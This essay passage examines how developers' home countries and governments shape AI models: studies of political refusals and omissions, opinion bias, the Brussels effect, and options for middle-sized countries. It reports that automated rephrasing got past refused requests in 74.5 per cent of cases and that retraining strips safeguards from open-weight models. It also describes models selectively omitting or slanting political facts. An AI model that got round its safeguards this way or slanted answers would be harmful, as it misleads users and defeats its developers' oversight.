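The American models in Liu and colleagues' test also refused far more often when a request concerned China. Their developers may have wanted to protect activists from arrest, or the models may have learned from training text that Chinese politics is a risky subject. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in six languages. Models from every region refused to answer or selectively omitted information, mostly on matters sensitive to the developer's home audience.

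*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared a model's answers to international survey questions with those of people in different countries. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Asking in another language did not reliably bring the answers closer to the views of its speakers. The maker's country can therefore influence a model's answers without any government requiring it.

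A government can also influence models that foreign companies build. Osmonbekov (2026) reported for Fortune in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'* that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Both models are American, so Chinese content rules cannot be the direct cause. A likelier cause is that Chinese-language training text contains a lot of state media and little of what censors removed.

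### What instructions and retraining can change

Users can get around many restrictions by rewording a request. Liu and colleagues used software to rephrase requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, and got the help they wanted in 74.5 per cent of cases. The software could try up to 64 versions, which few ordinary users would do. An organisation that deploys a model can get around restrictions once for all its users, by adding standing instructions or supplying the documents the model should rely on. Instructions have side effects, however. When Durmus and colleagues told their model to answer as someone from a particular country would, its answers moved towards that country's opinions but sometimes relied on stereotypes.

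Retraining can change an exported model further. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained on about 40,000 prompts covering subjects that China censors. In Perplexity's own tests, the new version answered questions on these subjects and reasoned about as well as the original. But *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) later found that a smaller version of R1 1776 began refusing some of these questions again after it was compressed to save memory. A buyer therefore has to test the exact copy it plans to use.

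Retraining can also remove restrictions that the buyer's own government would want to keep. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American evaluator CAISI, warns that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, even if the safeguards resist cleverly worded prompts. A newspaper can remove political censorship this way, and a criminal can remove a refusal to help with hacking. Stopping a model from refusing is also easier than correcting a slanted answer, because the training text may never have contained the missing facts.

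### Can importing countries change the product?

Large importers can also influence how AI is developed in the exporting country. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the way European Union rules become global practice without a treaty. In her account, this happens when a market is too large for companies to abandon, its regulators are strict and capable, and making a separate product for other countries would cost more than it saved. Other governments may then copy the law.

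A company will apply a European rule worldwide if following it outside Europe costs less per year than maintaining a separate European version of its product. For a rule about how developers train a model, a separate version could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, because the company might have to train a second model. For a ban on inferring employees' emotions, a separate version costs almost nothing, because the company can switch the feature off for European customers. European law should therefore affect how developers build and document models everywhere, but have much less effect on what employers outside Europe use them for.

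Experience with privacy law fits this reasoning. When the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the regulation's main rights to customers worldwide. Facebook instead moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe from its Irish terms of service to its American ones, which put them outside the regulation. Facebook's advertising business had more to lose than Microsoft did from applying the regulation everywhere.

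The evidence for AI is thinner. Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT in March 2023. The service returned a month later, after OpenAI added privacy notices and age checks. That same week, OpenAI let users everywhere keep their conversations out of training. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that parts of the EU's planned AI law would spread, especially through large American companies. The spread of company safety frameworks does not confirm this prediction, since many came before the law.

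Companies can also keep a product out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-processing Llama models from European companies, citing unpredictable regulation. China's rules have led to separate products rather than a global standard. In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman confirmed that Apple would use his company's AI for iPhones sold in China. Elsewhere, Apple uses OpenAI's technology in some iPhone features.

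### What middle-sized countries can choose

A country with 10 or 50 million people has much less power over a foreign developer than the EU does. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no such country can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can preserve a meaningful degree of control. Joint purchases, shared computing centres and common tests would spread the cost, but governments would have to agree on what they want. That is harder when one has a national developer to protect and another wants the cheapest system.

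Different suppliers create different kinds of dependence. In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its newest models for customers everywhere. Nobody can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded, but the model may come with political restrictions, and the ministry still needs chips to run it. Most of the best chips are American designs, which the US government can also control.

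Some countries adapt foreign models or build their own. Singapore's national AI programme trains models for Southeast Asian languages. It based earlier versions on American models, and in 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen. That same year, Swiss universities released Apertus, which they had trained from scratch, and published an account of its data. Apertus was less capable than the best foreign models, so a Swiss company that cared mainly about performance had reason to buy from abroad.

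A country can decide how its police, employers and welfare offices may use AI even if the AI was built abroad. A German works council has the same rights over employee monitoring whether the software comes from California or Hangzhou, and a city that buys Chinese cameras can forbid face matching. Governments can also test foreign systems. Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek and warned in 2026 that the model left out key facts and inserted Chinese propaganda when asked about Estonia's security.
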